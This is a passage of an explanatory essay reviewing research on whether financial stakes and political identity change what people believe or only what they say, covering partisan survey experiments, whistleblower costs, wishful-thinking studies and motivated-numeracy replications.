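| Insiders and outsiders see the same data from a source both trust | The gap narrows as evidence accumulates | Some of the gap remains |
| A product proves dangerous | Insiders who see the private data worry first | Insiders worry late, despite seeing the data |
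| Researchers hand out stakes at random | Estimates change only if people learn something | Estimates move in the stake's favour |

Some experiments on ownership assign stakes at random, which rules out self-selection but not differences in attention. A person who wins shares in a lottery may start reading about the company, and a change in their estimate could reflect what they have read. Researchers can separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of learning more by giving everyone the same evidence, or by including products that are known to be bad. Better-informed winners should become more pessimistic about a bad product, while winners who are protecting their shares should not.

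## The view that people know of dangers but do not speak

On this view, stakes and loyalties mainly change what people are willing to say, rather than what they believe. For example, an engineer might tell customers that a product is safe while privately putting the chance of a serious fault at 30 percent. Most people can keep quiet about a doubt more easily than they can change a belief at will, and an employer can punish only the doubts it hears about.

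### Paying people for the truth

The clearest experiments on expressive responding come from politics. In US surveys, supporters of the president's party usually describe the economy as healthier than opponents do. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) asked two national samples about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and paid a random group $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Among unpaid partisans, 39.6 percent of answers were wrong in a way that favored their own party and 28.1 percent were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias to 6.1 points. In the second survey, simply asking for accurate answers reduced the bias about as much as payment did.

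Bullock and three colleagues ran similar experiments, which Malka and Adelman (2022) review in *Expressive Survey Responding*. They placed each answer on a scale with the answer most favorable to Democrats at one end and the answer most favorable to Republicans at the other. In the first experiment, the average gap between the parties' supporters was 11.8 percent of the scale, and it fell to 5.3 percent when correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In the second, paying for correct answers cut the gap from 14.5 to 5.8 percent. The gap was 2.8 percent when respondents could also earn money by answering "don't know", which they did nearly half the time. If a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 25 cents, anyone less than 25 percent sure of their best guess earns more on average by answering "don't know".

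People also answer differently when a wrong answer is more likely to lose them money. In another experiment that Malka and Adelman review, Robbett and Matthews paid all participants for correct answers to political questions. Supporters of the two parties differed by about 5 points when each participant's own answer determined whether they were paid, and by about 13 points when a majority vote did. A voter knows as much as someone who answers alone but has less reason to use that knowledge, much like Kahan's citizen with an opinion on nuclear waste.

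These experiments also suggest another explanation for the research in which politically knowledgeable people seemed more biased. Some knowledgeable partisans may know the awkward answer and prefer not to give it. Prior and colleagues found that greater knowledge went with greater bias among respondents who had no incentive to be accurate, but not among those who had one.

### How much of the gap is insincere

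Paying people for correct answers can change how they reach an answer, as well as reveal beliefs they were hiding. Someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume it is high because they dislike the president, then think harder when a correct answer earns $2. Prior and colleagues accept that this kind of lazy inference could explain their results, as could deliberate cheerleading. If people were mostly hiding what they knew, payment should have increased the share of correct answers. That share rose from 32.3 to 36.5 percent in Prior's surveys, but Bullock's team found no increase.

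Payment may also prompt people to guess what the researchers want to hear. A Tesla owner who distrusts the road-safety regulator might give the regulator's crash figure to collect the money while still disbelieving it. Malka and Adelman also question the results for "don't know", because Bullock's team counted those answers as the middle of the scale. Suppose the two parties' supporters average 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and half of each group switches to "don't know", which counts as 50. The averages become 45 and 55, so the gap halves even if everyone's original guess was sincere.

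Some survey answers are very hard to explain as sincere. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, labelled only A and B, and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters. Most of that difference probably came from Trump voters showing support for him.

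The political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies of expressive responding. Payment and other methods of encouraging honesty reduced measured partisan bias by an average of about 25 percent, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. Some of the methods may have been too weak to remove all insincere answers, but the result gives little support to the idea that most partisan disagreement is not sincere.

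### What speaking up costs employees

Survey respondents risk very little by being honest, but employees who speak up can lose their jobs. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the federal securities regulator 7 percent. The researchers credited whoever first set events in motion, so they did not count Sherron Watkins, whom the press called Enron's whistleblower. They may also have credited journalists with stories that began as secret tips from staff.

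In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Among those who did, 82 percent alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

The best evidence that other employees were holding back comes from health care. Many frauds there fall under the False Claims Act, a US law that gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of health-care frauds but only 14 percent of those in other industries, and the gap remained after they controlled for other differences between industries. Since employees don't learn of a fraud just because there is a reward for reporting it, some of these whistleblowers would probably have known and kept quiet without the reward. Others may have looked for evidence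 because of the reward.

Fraud is a favourable case for this view. It is normally deliberate, so somebody inside the company must know about it, whereas a car can have a fatal fault that nobody has noticed. The sample also includes only frauds that were discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew about undiscovered frauds and never spoke.

In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act. According to the lawsuits, companies fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases, and only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. Companies opened an internal investigation in 6 percent, which might lead other employees to expect a warning to achieve nothing. But companies probably respond more often than that, because people whose employer fixed the problem had little reason to sue.

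Whistleblowers' annual incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 lower than those of similar colleagues one, five and ten years after they sued, although the researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood. Ordinary staff bore most of the loss. A loss of $6,000 a year comes to $60,000 over ten years, and the average whistleblower also took about a year to find a new job. An expected award of about $140,000 under the act helps offset these losses, but an engineer who reports a danger that involves no fraud can't claim one.

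### Options and silence

Share options make speaking up more expensive. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around a fraud's exposure. For the employee in the earlier example, who had options on 10,000 shares trading at $20, a fall of that size would cost $40,000. Even if the truth will come out anyway, an employee who stays silent may have time to sell before the price falls.

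Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower accusations.

This association does not prove that the options kept employees silent. A company short of cash may pay its staff in options and also have a reason to make its accounts look better than they are. Employees who already trust management may be more willing to accept options and slower to suspect fraud. Even if the options did reduce whistleblowing, they may have done so by making staff sincerely more optimistic, as the distortion view predicts. To settle the matter, researchers would need companies that granted options for reasons unrelated to their conduct, and some record of what the staff privately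 believed.

### Other reasons for silence

Employees without shares may keep quiet too. If they are dismissed, they can lose their salary and, if they are foreign, sometimes the right to stay in the country. A confidentiality agreement adds the threat of a lawsuit, which an employee may be unable to afford even if they would win. Exit agreements like those OpenAI once used can also put a departing employee's shares at risk. Loyalty would still be a reason to keep quiet even if the law removed all these threats. An engineer may worry that a public warning would put colleagues out of work or help a more careless competitor.

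Each person may also assume that someone else has reported the problem. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that everyone who knows of a fault will lose $100,000 if nobody reports it, while anyone who reports it loses $10,000. In the model's equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. If two people know, each stays silent 10 percent of the time, so there is a 1 percent chance that neither speaks. If ten people know, each stays silent 77 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to almost 8 percent.

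Silence can mislead colleagues who know less. A new engineer might assume that each of five colleagues would speak up half the time about a real danger, and never about an imaginary one. The engineer would then conclude that silence from all five is 32 times as likely if the product is safe as if it is dangerous. If each would really speak up only 5 percent of the time, the silence is only about 1.3 times as likely. The engineer becomes far too confident that the product is safe, even without wishful thinking.

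### Telling silence from sincere belief

Investigators can compare what people say in public with what they write in private, how they bet and what they do. Someone hiding a doubt should seem more worried in private, while a sincere believer should seem equally confident in both. The comparison has to involve the same person, claim and period. If a chief executive calls a product safe while an engineer writes that it isn't, the two may simply disagree.

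Private messages, such as those Boeing employees exchanged about the 737 MAX, are useful evidence of what people believed because their writers were not addressing the public. But people exaggerate and joke with colleagues, and a worried engineer may write a memo mainly for self-protection. Staff testimony, as in the Theranos case, can explain what people meant at the time, though the witnesses testify after learning how things turned out.

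Paying people for accurate forecasts avoids some of the problems with paying them for correct answers about known facts. Respondents can't look up the answer, and they have no reason to guess the researchers' opinion, because later events will show who was right. Suppose a company's staff publicly put the chance of a recall at 5 percent but bet privately as if it were 20 percent, and that 40 percent of similar products are recalled. Insincerity would account for 15 points of the 35-point error. The other 20 points would be a sincere mistake, which could come from wishful thinking or ignorance.

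Much political disagreement remains even when people are paid to answer accurately. Graham paid people for accurate economic forecasts after Trump won the presidency, and the gap between the parties' supporters shrank only from 0.44 to 0.38 standard deviations, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

Malka and Adelman describe a study by Allcott and colleagues that looked at both beliefs and behaviour. In April 2020, Democrats predicted more Covid-19 cases than Republicans did, and paying participants for accuracy did not narrow the gap. Mobile phone location data showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties, as one would expect if the difference in beliefs was sincere. But payment greatly narrowed the gap in predictions of public approval for Trump's handling of the pandemic, so sincerity can vary from one question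 to the next.

People's personal use of a product is most informative about whether they believe it is safe when they would suffer the harm themselves. An engineer who praises a car's software but switches it off whenever their children are in the car probably has doubts about it. Investigators learn much less from personal use when a product mainly endangers strangers.

Even people with private doubts may not act on them. Malka and Adelman argue that partisans who concede an awkward fact often find another way to stay loyal, for example by accepting that the economy has worsened but denying that their president is to blame. An engineer could likewise admit a fault in a private message and then decide that it hardly matters.

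### Why the remedies differ

Someone who knows of a danger but fears the consequences of reporting it needs a safer way to speak, such as an anonymous channel or legal protection from retaliation. Legal protection alone may not be enough. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, affected whistleblowing by employees.

The evidence for rewards is stronger. Besides the health-care comparison, Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports Heemin Lee's finding that laws combining rewards with protection can help deter fraud. But a reward also gives the accuser a financial interest, so investigators need to check the accusation as carefully as the company's denial.

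These measures do little for an engineer who wrongly believes that the product is safe, because that engineer has nothing to report. Independent tests are more likely to help, as is Kunda's exercise, in which people ask how they would have judged a study if it had found the opposite. Protected reporting can still help indirectly if the engineer is confident because colleagues have not raised concerns. But if everyone shares the mistake, nobody will report a problem, and managers may take that as evidence that the product is safe.

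## Whether a financial stake changes what people believe

The clearest evidence on whether a stake changes beliefs comes from experiments that assign stakes at random, which rules out self-selection, and pay participants for accuracy, so insincere answers cost them money.

### Forecasts by people who want a price to rise or fall

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) ran such an experiment with 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied business, finance or economics. They saw charts described as wheat prices and forecast the price on day 100, which always lay between £4,000 and £16,000. About half were "Farmers", most of whom earned £1 for every £1,000 that price was above £4,000. The rest were "Bakers", who had to buy wheat and so earned more when the price was low. Both groups saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts.

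On average, Farmers forecast prices £452 higher than Bakers did (95 percent confidence interval about £210 to £690), a gap of 3.8 percent of the possible range. Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted to shading their forecasts, and including them reduces the gap to £390. A cautious Farmer could forecast a low price as insurance, because the accuracy bonus would then pay out when the wheat sold badly. Such hedging narrows the gap, so the real difference in belief may have been larger.

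The gap was £635 on the six charts that left students least confident and £269 on the other six. In Mayraz's model, a stake shifts a person's forecast by ψκσ², where ψ is the person's general optimism, κ is how much they gain when the price moves by £1, and σ² is the variance of their uncertainty. Doubling the standard deviation of that uncertainty therefore quadruples the shift.

Higher payments for accuracy did not reduce the bias. A leading economic theory assumes that people weigh the comfort of a hopeful belief against the harm of being wrong. If they do, raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 should have cut the gap to a fifth of its size. The gap was £298 with a £1 bonus, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase could be due to chance, but the results were inconsistent with the predicted fall. Mayraz also halved the stake for 26 students, and the gap was about half as large, but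 this group was too small to rule out chance.

*Farmers and Bakers* (Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, 2022) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment online, which produced the opposite result. The 55 Bakers forecast prices $427 higher on average than the 62 Farmers did, so people leaned towards the price that would hurt them. The researchers describe an $8 participation fee and a $10 reward for a forecast within $50 of the correct price, but no payment that depended on the price itself, so the stake may have been imaginary. If it was real, hedging could have outweighed wishful thinking, which would fit the finding that only Farmers with a high tolerance for risk were optimistic.

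People may be more prone to wishful thinking about threats than about profits. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants, who earned a bonus for identifying which of two types of pattern appeared on a screen. One type brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or a loss of money, whatever the participant answered. Participants identified the threatening patterns less accurately than the harmless ones, and the difference was greater when the patterns were ambiguous. When the researchers described the money as a possible gain instead of a possible loss, the wishful thinking disappeared and participants were somewhat pessimistic.

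Engelmann and colleagues also varied the accuracy bonus by a factor of up to 200. In three experiments, a larger bonus made people concentrate harder but did not make them more accurate or less biased. In a fourth, participants could study each pattern for as long as they liked, and a larger bonus did reduce the bias among those who made more effort and became more accurate. It is still unsettled whether people distort their beliefs less when mistakes have worse consequences, but higher stakes seem to help mainly when people can use the extra effort to learn the truth. A driver who fears a crash has a strong reason to judge the car's software accurately, but cannot drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure its death rate.

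### Taking a side in a dispute

Many real stakes come with a role, such as defending a design or representing a client. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments in which they and their colleagues randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Before trying to negotiate a settlement, both sides read the same case file and earned money for accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $14,500 higher than the defendants'.

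In another version, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Six percent of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of pairs who knew their roles before reading. Most of the effect on bargaining therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence. This matches the distortion view's prediction that a stake has more influence if people receive it before they see the facts.

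Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate information selectively, but Mayraz points out that they may do so without wishful thinking. Someone preparing to argue the plaintiff's case may focus on the plaintiff's best evidence and then base their prediction on what they remember. An engineer who spends months preparing the case that a product is safe could become overconfident in the same way, even without owning shares.

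Legal training does not appear to stop people from favouring their own side. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier studies found lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. Babcock and Loewenstein found that bargainers reached agreement more often after considering the weaknesses of their own case, an exercise designed to reduce their bias.

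In experiments published in 2010, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to value a company that was for sale, some of them as auditors for the buyer or the seller. The auditors' public valuations favoured their own side, and so did their private estimates, even though the researchers gave them clear incentives to be objective. If the auditors had only been pleasing their clients, their private estimates should have been much closer together. The researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

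### When a stake does not make people optimistic

Kai Barron tested how people respond to good and bad news about money, in a study that Engelmann and colleagues cite as a null result. He told 222 people in London and Berlin that a computer had picked one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. Participants knew how likely each urn was to be picked, and they updated their estimates of which urn it was as the computer drew balls from it. Some would receive £10 if it was one urn and 10 pence if it was the other, while a comparison group would receive 10 pence either way.

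A person who starts at 50 percent and sees a blue ball should become 62.5 percent sure that it came from the mostly blue urn. On average, participants came close to the correct answers and responded about equally to draws that raised or lowered their chance of winning £10. Barron measured how much the payments led people to hedge and corrected for it, but still found no bias towards good news. He also found no sign that pessimists' errors had cancelled out those of a large group of optimists.

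Ownership can even make people more pessimistic. In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) asked online workers to buy three of six imaginary goods that at first looked identical. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising in price in any round, which participants estimated over 15 rounds. Only the numbers of rises and falls mattered, not their order. Someone who began with no idea of a good's chance of rising and then saw nine rises and six falls should have estimated it at 10/17, or about 59 percent.

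Participants made nearly correct estimates for goods they did not own, but they overreacted to news about goods they owned, becoming too optimistic after a price rise and too pessimistic after a fall. Theories in which owners believe what they want would predict optimism in both cases. The pattern was the same when the researchers assigned the goods instead of letting participants pick them.

Hartzmark and colleagues attribute owners' overreaction to news about their goods to attention. People also overreacted to news about goods they did not own when the researchers asked them only about those goods. The researchers also gave people one of two portable phone chargers and showed them real customer reviews. Owners usually want more money to give up an object than other people would pay for it. Good reviews doubled this gap, and bad reviews eliminated it.

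Survey data show a similar pattern. Chicago Booth's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own* reports that, in a consumer survey covering 2002 to 2019, shareholders' expectations of the stock market responded about twice as strongly to recent returns as other people's did. But shareholders may also differ from other people in ways the survey did not record.

These results complicate any comparison between owners and outsiders. Owners who overreact to news will look like wishful thinkers after a good run and will seem more worried than everyone else after a bad one. A researcher who surveys them only during a good year can't tell overreaction from wishful thinking.

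### Choice, self-image and vagueness

Choosing a product can affect beliefs in a way that owning it does not. Hajdu and Krusper (2024), in *How Does Choice Affect Beliefs?*, showed people pairs of investment portfolios whose chances of paying out were unknown. Participants could work out which portfolio was better, but not how good either one was. Some chose a portfolio and others received one at random. Participants in both groups earned £3 if their portfolio paid out in a randomly selected round.

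Choosing a portfolio widened the difference between people's estimates for the two portfolios by 5.1 percentage points, almost entirely because they gave lower estimates for the one they rejected. People who received a portfolio without choosing it showed no significant bias in its favour. The effect disappeared when participants gave their estimates before recording their choice. By analogy, someone who buys a car may judge its safety fairly but judge the rival model too harshly.

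Self-image also matters in some experiments. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues gave participants €8 in each round and asked how much of it they wanted to invest. Before deciding, participants saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, which was too short to count them. If there were more red dots than blue, the investment succeeded and earned 75 cents for each euro invested. Otherwise, the invested money was lost. In some rounds the investor bore the full loss, while in others a stranger bore three quarters of it.

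An investor who bears the full loss can expect to profit only if the chance of success is above 57 percent. If a stranger covers three-quarters of the loss, that threshold falls to 25 percent. Between the two thresholds, the stranger's expected loss is greater than the investor's expected gain. An investor who comes to believe that the chance is 60 percent can therefore invest without feeling selfish.

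Investors were more optimistic and invested more when a stranger would share the loss, even though the grids were equally informative. Their extra optimism explained about a third of the increase in investment. In other rounds, they had the same protection from losses but nobody else had to pay. They were then no more optimistic than when they bore the full loss, and they invested less than when they could harm a stranger. Employees with share options are in a similar position if their product mainly endangers the public.

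Thaler (2020), in *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people favour good news that has no bearing on their self-image or their finances. He asked 1,030 people about topics such as infant mortality and the survival of children with leukaemia. Each person gave a guess that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was equally likely to be always right or always wrong.

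Because each person thought both messages equally likely to be true, neither message gave them a reason to trust the source more. This avoids the problem of prior beliefs that affects many experiments on motivated reasoning. Participants put the chance that the source was truthful at 57.7 percent after good news and 58.5 percent after bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thaler ruled out an effect even half as large as those he had found for politics and for people's own performance. But nobody in the experiment stood to gain if fewer children died, so the result shows only that good news about other people is not enough to produce motivated reasoning.

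The table compares the experiments in which people had something to gain or lose.

| Experiment | How people got their stake | Evidence | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat prices, Oxford | Assigned | Vague | Favoured the stake |
| Wheat prices, online | Assigned, possibly imaginary | Vague | Went against the stake |
| Lawsuit | Assigned | Vague | Favoured the stake |
| Shocks and losses | Assigned | Vague | Favoured the stake, but not when the money was a gain |
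| Investments with shared losses | Chose how much to invest | Vague | Favoured the stake when a stranger could lose |
| Pairs of portfolios | Assigned or chosen | Clear ranking, vague quality | Favoured the stake only after a choice |
| Urns | Assigned | Known odds | No bias |
| Six goods | Assigned or chosen | Clear counts of rises and falls | Overreacted to good and bad news |

The studies that found wishful thinking differ most clearly from the others in how vague their evidence was. Within single experiments, the bias was also stronger when price charts were harder to interpret or patterns were more ambiguous. Huseynov and colleagues assigned cattle producers to be buyers or sellers and asked them to predict the prices of bulls from videos. The producers were optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they received data on the animals' breeding value. However, the online wheat experiment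 found no wishful thinking even though its evidence was vague.

A financial stake can change what people believe even when they did not choose it and their self-image is not involved. The Oxford students did not choose their roles, and a high wheat price would not have reflected well on them. Self-image may matter more when a profitable action could hurt someone else. Most experiments with a clear result gave participants vague evidence, and the evidence about rare disasters is even vaguer.

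### Neighbours who earn money from wind turbines

Outside the laboratory, researchers have compared people who live near the same technology but differ in whether they profit from it. In 2009 Eja Pedersen, Frits van den Berg and two colleagues published a survey of 725 people who lived near wind turbines in the Netherlands. About one in seven earned money from the turbines, for example by owning one or a share in one. Those who did reported almost no annoyance at the noise, although it was at least as loud for them as for their neighbours.

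Later research supports the association. *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound* (van Kamp and van den Berg, 2021) describes a review of 43 studies in which turbine noise was associated with annoyance. The strength of the link depended partly on people's sensitivity to noise, their attitude to turbines and whether they benefited financially.

Being annoyed by a noise is different from believing it is dangerous. Staniek and Miterska (2025), in *Analysis of Noise Generated by Wind Turbines*, define annoyance as a spontaneous, unwanted reaction to sound, which depends on more than loudness. A resident may hate the noise but consider it harmless, or hardly notice it but worry about its effects on health. Money could therefore make the noise more bearable without changing what residents believe about its dangers.

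Turbine owners also select themselves, since people who dislike turbines are less likely to invest in one or offer land for it. Those who do take part may have more say over where the turbines stand, and van Kamp and van den Berg report growing evidence that people are less annoyed when they can participate in siting decisions. The Dutch survey cannot separate the effect of income from the effect of having a say.

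*Evaluation of Quality of Life of Those Living near a Wind Farm* (Mroczek, Banaś and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 1,277 people in Poland who lived within two kilometres of an existing or planned wind farm. Residents who expected to gain financially rated their general health higher than those who did not. This is only indirect evidence about beliefs, because the survey asked how healthy people felt, not whether they thought turbines were dangerous. Healthier people may also be more hopeful about money. A stronger test would give some residents, chosen at random, a share of the income and ask everyone to estimate the same health risk before and after.

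### Mortgage specialists who bought homes

In 2014 the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong published a study of whether people who worked with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis had privately expected house prices to collapse. These securities paid investors from the repayments on large numbers of home loans, so their value depended on borrowers continuing to pay. The economists compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in the business with those of 400 lawyers and 400 financial analysts who did not specialise in housing.

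Between 2004 and 2006, many managers put their own money into the housing market that their employers were telling investors to trust, buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. The managers also increased their exposure to house prices more aggressively than the comparison groups did. If they had foreseen the crash, they should have sold their homes, moved somewhere cheaper or at least put off buying, but on average they did none of these things.

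This is strong evidence against the idea that most of these managers knew of the danger and kept quiet. It is weaker evidence that their jobs caused their optimism, because people who already expected house prices to rise may have been more willing to enter the business. Large bonuses may also have let managers afford homes they wanted for other reasons, although someone who expected a crash would still have had good reason to rent. The economists studied averages, so a minority of managers may have seen the crisis coming.

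The managers chose to buy their homes, so the purchases are better evidence of sincerity than company shares that they might have been unable to sell. They are weaker evidence of whether the managers understood the loans they were selling, because a manager could have known that some borrowers would default and still expected house prices in general to keep rising.

### How large the effect is

In the clearest experiments, financial stakes changed people's estimates modestly. The gap between the Oxford Farmers and Bakers was less than 4 percent of the price range, and choosing a portfolio widened the difference in estimates by about 5 percentage points. The bias in Google's prediction markets was about 10 points, though financial stakes may not explain all of it.

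A small bias can matter a lot or very little, depending on how it builds up. Suppose a stake raises someone's confidence that a product is safe from 50 to 55 percent, which multiplies the odds of safety by 1.22. In Mayraz's model, the stake would multiply the odds by the same factor whatever the person believed at first. An engineer who would otherwise put the risk of a disaster at 1 percent would therefore put it at about 0.8 percent, which would rarely change a decision.

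If the engineer instead misjudges each new piece of evidence by the same factor, ten reports that should have left the estimate at 1 percent would leave it at about 0.14 percent. The experiments do not show which description is more accurate, because most took place in a single session and involved small sums of money. Participants also mainly judged prices, dots and court awards, whereas an engineer may spend years judging the safety of one product with a large part of their savings at stake.

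## Whether identity changes how people judge evidence

Researchers can't assign lifelong political identities at random, as they can financial stakes, so experiments on identity usually vary whether the evidence supports or contradicts the view held by a participant's political side. The best known of these experiments tested whether skill with numbers protects people from bias, and the researchers concluded that it makes the bias worse.

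### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, report an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Everyone took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person also read about one fictional study and saw its results in a table. For some people, the study tested a new skin cream:

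| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. In these figures, users did worse, since 75 percent of the 298 users got better, compared with 84 percent of the 128 non-users. Two shortcuts give the wrong answer. One is to compare the number of users who got better with the number who got worse (223 against 75). The other is to compare the number of users who got better with the number of non-users who did (223 against 107), which *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* describes as a common error. This second comparison ignores the difference in size between the groups.

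Other participants saw the same four numbers as the results of a study of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The columns now showed the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban and sometimes that it was more likely to fall.

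Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. On the skin cream version, liberals and conservatives did equally well, and 75 percent of the most numerate tenth were right. On the gun ban version, only 57 percent of the most numerate tenth were right, and the errors depended on people's politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got seven numeracy questions right with people who got three right. The less numerate group were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it suited their side than if it suited the other. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been quite small.

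The researchers think that numerate people did the full calculation only when they disliked the quick answer. If the table shows 223 cities with a ban and less crime, a liberal may glance at that number, conclude that the ban works and stop. A conservative has a reason to keep looking, and one who is good with numbers will work out the ratio. This resembles Kruglanski's "freezing", in which people's wishes affect when they stop searching. When the correct answer suited them, numerate conservatives did 21 points better than less numerate ones, and numerate liberals did 32 points better. When it didn't, the differences were only 3 and 11 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

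Prior beliefs probably mattered too. Someone of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when the data linked the ban to more crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to fail. As critics of such experiments have argued, people who trust their prior beliefs can look just like people defending their side.

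### What the replications found

In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), 76 Brown University students each worked through nine problems of this kind, and the main analysis covered 55 of the students. They did better when the correct answer suited their views, but the more numerate students were no more biased than the others. The paper's abstract reported a failure to replicate the original finding.

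In emails published in a statistics blog post, *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan objected that the study was too small and that its participants were too alike in both politics and numeracy. Only one of the 76 students described themselves as conservative. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word, while Sloman stood by the result and pointed out that they had collected more answers from each student. Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, sided with Kahan. Extra problems give a more precise score for each student, but comparing more and less numerate people requires many people of both kinds, so the study is weak evidence for or against an effect of numeracy.

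Larger studies have mostly found the political bias but not the extra bias among highly numerate people. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans tables about immigration and did not find that the highly numerate were more polarised. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, report that in a study of refugee policy by Lind and colleagues, 69 percent of people answered correctly when the result fitted their beliefs and 51 percent when it did not.

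In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) wrote that a recent preregistered replication had found no evidence that numeracy strengthens the bias. But in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) class the 2021 results as mixed. They count one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the original pattern, six that failed to, and three that had mixed results.

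Kahan argued that the failures might be due to small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original authors confirmed that it was representative enough. Participants saw the original numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the result suited their side. For gun control, the original topic, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

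Participants were still 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their political side. This advantage fell to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what participants already believed about the topic. Participants whose prior belief matched the correct answer were a further 6 points more likely to answer correctly.

The evidence still supports the simpler claim that people read data more accurately when it favours their side, but it no longer supports the claim that people who are good with numbers are more biased because they use their skill mainly to defend their side. It is not quite certain that identity causes the remaining 8 points, because a survey question measures prior belief imperfectly and a better measure might explain more of the gap.

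The simpler claim also fails on some topics. In October 2020 Maguire and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans tables about Covid-19. One table compared the side effects of a vaccine with those of a placebo, and this was the closest of these tests to a judgement about a product's safety. The researchers expected Democrats to be better than Republicans at spotting that the vaccine increased side effects, because some Democratic politicians had voiced doubts about a vaccine released under Trump. But the two parties' supporters did not differ significantly in how they read the tables on the vaccine, masks, lockdowns or the drug hydroxychloroquine. People seemed to rely on what they already believed. On a politically neutral question, whether a dry cough was more common with Covid-19 than with flu, 86 percent saw evidence that it was, although only some of them had a table that showed this.

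Clearer evidence can reduce the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues showed British participants a table about whether support for extremism had grown in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Participants were again more accurate when the correct answer fitted their ideology. In the first experiment, 974 people saw the table a second time with an explanation of how to do the calculation, and the bias shrank only slightly. In the second, the table included the percentages, and the bias shrank substantially.

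Ballarini and Sloman also gave some students a choice of interpretations, including the correct one, before they answered. The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results fell from 25 points to 3 among the more numerate students, and from 26 to 11 among the less numerate. But the less numerate students also became less accurate overall, so their gap may have narrowed partly because they got nearly all the answers wrong.

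### Experiments that remove the role of prior belief

The method Thaler used to study reactions to good news about other people avoids the problem of prior beliefs. In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022), he applied it to politics. About 1,000 Americans answered questions on nine politically charged topics, such as crime under Obama and the effect of admitting refugees.

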